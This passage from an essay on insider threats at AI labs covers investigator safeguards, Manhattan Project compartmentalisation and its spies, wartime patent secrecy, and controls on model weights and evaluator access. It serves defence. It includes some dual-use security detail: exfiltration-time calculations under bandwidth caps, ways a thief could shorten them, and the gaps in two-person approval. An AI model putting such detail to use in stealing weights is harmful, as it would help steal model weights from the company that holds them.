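These laws mostly help after an employer has retaliated. To prevent misuse, a company needs rules that limit its own investigators. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* advises regular audits, feedback from employees, and investigations that look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. A company could add some specific limits:

- A written policy says what the company collects, for what purpose and for how long, and forbids using it to find out who complained.
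- Opening a named person's messages requires a stated reason and approval from someone outside the security team and outside that person's chain of command.
- Investigators may not search an employee's contacts with regulators, lawyers or the internal reporting channel without approval from independent counsel.
- The board receives the number of searches and their outcomes, and an outside auditor checks a sample.

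No trial shows that these limits prevent abuse, and each one slows an urgent investigation. A company can allow for emergencies by letting the security team suspend an employee's access to the weights immediately, without stopping their pay, while the team waits for permission to read their messages.

The audit should include the investigators' own searches. Investigators can see which employees are in debt, who has quarrelled with a manager and which downloads set off an alarm, so a foreign service would gain more from befriending an investigator than from befriending most engineers. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, hacked into his supervisor's computer.

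## Compartmentalisation: the Manhattan Project and access to weights

An employer can limit how much a friend could get from its employees without interfering in their friendships. Compartmentalisation does this by giving each person access only to what their work requires. Its largest historical test was the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945.

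### Groves's rule and the exception at Los Alamos

At its peak the Manhattan Project employed 160,000 people in 39 states and Canada, according to the Library of Congress. To keep the work secret, Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, relied on compartmentalisation, which he called "the very heart of security" in his memoir. His rule was that people should know everything they needed for their own job and nothing else. The Nuclear Museum notes that staff could discuss their work only with designated supervisors, and that nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Most workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know they were helping to make a bomb.

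Groves also thought the rule made people more productive, because they had to "stick to their knitting". According to *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995), he saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical components. But a physicist who is still working out what to build needs to know what it is for, whereas a contractor can build a pump from a drawing without knowing its purpose.

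At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons, director Robert Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia where scientists could hear about one another's problems. Groves tolerated them and instead controlled the site's contact with the outside world. The army fenced and guarded the site, censored the mail and restricted travel.

The colloquia probably mattered most in 1944. That summer, measurements showed that plutonium from reactors would not work in the planned design, which fired one piece of material into another. The laboratory switched to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. Physicists, chemists, metallurgists and explosives experts had about a year to make it work, and no single speciality could have done it alone. Klaus Fuchs was one of the theorists who worked on implosion.

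### Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass

Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. In 1941, after joining the British bomb project, he asked Jürgen Kuczynski, another exiled German communist, to put him in touch with Soviet intelligence. Kuczynski's sister Ursula later became his handler. Fuchs moved to New York in late 1943 to work on separating uranium, and passed papers there to Harry Gold, an American chemist who worked as a Soviet courier. Gold lost track of him when Fuchs left for Los Alamos, and found him again through Fuchs's sister in Massachusetts. In June 1945 Fuchs gave Gold a description of the plutonium bomb.

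Theodore Hall came to Los Alamos from Harvard at 18. In October 1944, on leave in New York, he decided to offer the Soviet Union what he knew. His former roommate Saville Sax helped him look for a contact and then carried messages for him. No recruiter had spent months cultivating Hall. He said decades later that he had feared an American monopoly on the atomic bomb.

David Greenglass, an army machinist, is the clearest case of recruitment through a personal relationship. His sister Ethel was married to Julius Rosenberg, who was already running a group of Soviet sources. Rosenberg sent his request for information through Greenglass's wife, Ruth, when she visited her husband in New Mexico for their wedding anniversary in November 1944. Greenglass supplied sketches of the moulds for the explosives.

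In two of these three cases, friends and relatives provided a way to reach Soviet intelligence more than a reason to spy. Fuchs and Hall had already decided to spy, but each needed someone he trusted to find a Soviet officer. Oscar Seborer, another Los Alamos spy, whom historians publicly identified only in 2019, also had relatives in the network.

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American plutonium design, and historians commonly think that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. The design leaked from Los Alamos, the site that broke Groves's rule, but this is only partial support for the rule, because spies had most reason to go where the design was. Stricter compartments inside the laboratory might have kept Greenglass from learning what his moulds were for, but they would have done less to stop Fuchs, who needed to understand implosion because he was helping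 to invent it.

Soviet intelligence exposed more of its own network by breaking its compartments. In June 1945 Gold's superior had him visit Fuchs in Santa Fe and then Greenglass in Albuquerque on the same weekend, to save a trip. Gold later said he had objected. After Fuchs confessed in 1950, the FBI found Gold, and Gold led it to Greenglass, who led it to the Rosenbergs.

### What contemporaries thought secrecy cost

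Edward Condon, the associate director of Los Alamos, resigned after about six weeks. He wrote to Oppenheimer that he could not judge how much espionage there was, but that the extreme concern with security was "morbidly depressing".

The physicist Richard Feynman described a more dangerous consequence of compartmentalisation in his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. A colleague visiting Oak Ridge saw workers moving tanks of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They saw no reason not to. The army had told them roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and the plant would never hold that much in one place. Nobody had told them that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons can start a chain reaction in far less material. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain, and told him to say, if the officers hesitated, that Los Alamos could not take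 responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew how it worked. The officer in charge agreed after a few minutes, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

Feynman also ran a group of young soldiers who did calculations on punched-card machines without knowing why. They completed three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them about the bomb, they completed nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate, although they also found better ways to run the machines. Feynman was a gifted storyteller looking back 30 years, so the figure deserves some caution. The Oak Ridge story matters more, because it shows a safety failure that the people closest to the hazard could not have noticed.

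Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, made the largest claim. He argued after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by about 18 months, because separate groups each held part of the evidence that enough uranium-235 could be obtained. His figure is a guess about what would have happened without compartments, and he also objected to who was in charge. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves recalled a warning from the science administrator James Conant that Szilard wanted the scientists to run the project. Groves was not a neutral witness either, since he had tried to have Szilard interned.

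### Secret patents and later inventions

Another wartime policy comes closer to an experiment. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their applications secret. It issued about 11,200 orders, on roughly one application in 25, for inventions such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945, so an application from 1940 might have stayed secret for years and one from 1945 for only months.

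Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that difference to study what secrecy did to later research. He could not simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones, because officials had picked out the more important inventions. He compared each secret patent with others of the same type and year, and then asked whether the gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter:

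gain from shorter secrecy = (secret − ordinary, 1945 filings) − (secret − ordinary, 1940 filings)

Among inventors who had no government research contract, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited by later patents than those from 1940, and received about 1.65 times as many citations. Patents that officials considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, which suggests the secrecy itself made the difference. The gap appeared mainly in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed later inventions more than it prevented them.

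Firms were also more likely to stop patenting in a field when the office had made a larger share of their wartime applications in it secret, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. Gross also searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical words from patents. About a tenth of the words from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946.

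As far as he could measure, the orders did keep information secret. Words that first appeared in secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the orders ended.

This evidence doesn't measure the effect of Groves's rules directly, because Gross left out the Manhattan Project's own patents, which stayed secret after 1945. The orders also cut inventors off from outsiders, whereas compartments inside a company cut colleagues off from each other. Companies may still learn something from the government research contractors, who could ask permission to share a secret invention with suppliers they trusted. Secrecy had no detectable effect on citations of the contractors' patents. The contractors differed from other firms in other ways, but the result fits the idea that secrecy does less harm when people have a quick way to ask for exceptions.

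### Keeping people away from the weights

Model weights are far easier to compartmentalise than a bomb design was. Most people who use a model can work through what RAND calls a "copy-resistant" interface, where a researcher sends text or a program to a guarded server and gets back only the answer.

A small number of engineers still have to move the weights, for example to a new data centre. A company can require two people to approve each copy they make. Software can enforce this by encrypting the weights and splitting the key into, say, five shares, so that any two together unlock the file but one alone does not. Permission can also expire after a few hours, so that engineers don't keep access they no longer need. The weights are still vulnerable while the model is running, because ordinary chips have to decrypt them to use them. Some newer chips encrypt their memory to stop even the machine's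 administrators from reading it.

The last tool is a cap on how fast data can leave the servers. At 10 megabits per second, copying the two-terabyte model from the earlier example would take:

16 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁷ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 18.5 days

Over an uncapped gigabit line, copying the weights took 4.4 hours. Honest users would barely notice the cap, because ten megabits per second carries about 300,000 tokens of text a second, enough for some 6,000 people each receiving 50 tokens a second. Images and video would need more. A thief would have to leave room for that ordinary traffic, and one who tried to hide by using only 1 percent of the capped line would need five years. But storing each weight in half a byte would cut the theft to under five days if the thief used the whole capped line. The delay also helps only if somebody is watching for the theft, and a cap does nothing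 to stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it used two-person authorisation and limits on outgoing bandwidth. It has not published enough detail for outsiders to work out how long it would take to steal the weights.

### One recruit or two

A simple model shows what smaller groups and joint approval could achieve. Suppose each of *n* people with access has a chance *p* of being recruited in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a recruiter gets at least one of them is:

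1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1 percent, this comes to about 63 percent for 1,000 people and 5 percent for 50. If stealing the weights takes two recruits, the chance of having at least two is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

That gives about 26 percent for 1,000 people and 0.1 percent for 50. The per-person rate of 0.1 percent is invented, since nobody knows the real one, but for any small rate, joint approval helps a small group much more than a large one.

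Three of the model's assumptions understate the risk to the company. One is that recruits stay in place only until the end of the year, when in fact they can remain longer. Over ten years, if none left or got caught, the chance of two recruits among the 50 would rise to about 9 percent.

A recruiter who learns that only 50 people have access will also concentrate on them. If the same effort goes into 50 people instead of 1,000, each person's risk of being recruited rises 20-fold, to 2 percent a year, and the chance of at least one recruit returns to about 64 percent. In that case, limiting access does not by itself lower the chance of a recruit, but it still makes other protection practical, since a security team can get to know 50 people and brief each of them on recruitment approaches.

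The third assumption, independence, fails because colleagues make friends. Greenglass did not face the same odds as a stranger once his brother-in-law was working for Moscow, and Ahmad Abouammo introduced his Saudi contact to another Twitter employee. Suppose that a lone recruit has some chance of winning over a colleague:

| People with access | One recruit is enough | Two needed, all independent | Two needed, recruit persuades a colleague 10% of the time | Two needed, recruit persuades a colleague 50% of the time |
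|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% | 30% | 45% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.5% |

In the small group, a one-in-ten chance of persuasion makes a successful theft about five times as likely. Even then, the company is much safer with two-person approval than if one person could act alone.

The colleague may not need persuading. Somebody scanned Linwei Ding's badge at Google while he was in China, probably as a favour. An engineer who trusts the person at the next desk may approve a request to copy weights without reading it. A company can reduce this risk by having software choose the second approver at random. If there were 49 possible approvers and only one was the thief's friend, the software would choose that friend about 2 percent of the time, and repeatedly cancelling and resubmitting the request would look suspicious. The approver should also see how much data will be moved and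 where it will go.

### Why insights resist the same treatment

None of these tools works well on algorithmic insights, which can be too small to trigger a cap and which many colleagues may need to know. A company can still divide its know-how into compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the burden with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different mixtures. In a company without compartments, she asks a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. With informal need-to-know rules, her manager asks the recipe team's leader, who sends a summary. Under formal compartments, a cleared researcher writes a version that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer. At the strictest level, Dr Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two people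 prepare her answer, a security officer reviews it, and someone carries it to her on a storage device.

Each step would make a recruited colleague less useful to a spy, but it would also make Dr Chen less likely to ask a second question, and the recipe team less likely to notice from her first one that they have missed something. Experts in the study who stressed either the need for strong security or its cost generally accepted both, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

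AI coding assistants add a newer problem, because one that can read all of the company's code may answer a question with material from a compartment the person asking isn't allowed to enter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' fourth level would bar assistants that run outside the company's own machines, which would be a serious loss for engineers who now rely on them.

Safety research can suffer even from controls meant only for weights. Some researchers study the numbers that a model produces internally as it works. If a model uses 10,000 two-byte numbers to represent each token at one stage of its calculation, a monthly allowance of 1 gigabyte, as in RAND's example, covers only 50,000 tokens at that stage:

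10⁹ bytes ÷ 20,000 bytes per token = 50,000 tokens

That is less than half a novel. Researchers can get around this by running their analysis where the weights are stored and exporting only the results, but someone has to build the system for them. Strictly compartmentalising insights could be worse, because the staff who run a risky process may not know what makes it risky, as happened at Oak Ridge.

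### METR's access to Anthropic

Outside evaluators need to see across compartments, which makes them attractive to a recruiter. George Koval had this kind of access on the Manhattan Project. He was a Soviet-trained agent whom the US army drafted and sent to Oak Ridge without knowing he was an agent. His job was to check radiation safety, so he could go from building to building while other workers stayed in their own.

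In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access close to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The six have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

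METR also uses compartments. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy and code names such as "playful-panda" for unreleased models. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. Staff practise answering awkward questions and learn that even denying access to a model can reveal information, because it narrows down which models they can access. Evaluators are already targets, and METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

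Showing readers the evidence is the harder problem. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and draws on access that began in August. Most of the team judged that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

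Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a measurement of what makes research faster is close to being an algorithmic insight. But the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", a phrase quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that they made the work harder to check. This difficulty came from secrecy about know-how. Locking up the weights would have deprived the public of very little here, because METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models, and worked from records and interviews.

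Friendship complicates this kind of trust too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An evaluator with friends at a company may judge it too kindly, much as an engineer may approve a friend's request too quickly. The same ties could give a recruiter a way into the company through METR.

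A second evaluator with no such ties could check the redacted evidence and say whether METR read it fairly. That would give the public better grounds for trusting the result, but it would also give recruiters a few more people to target through personal relationships.
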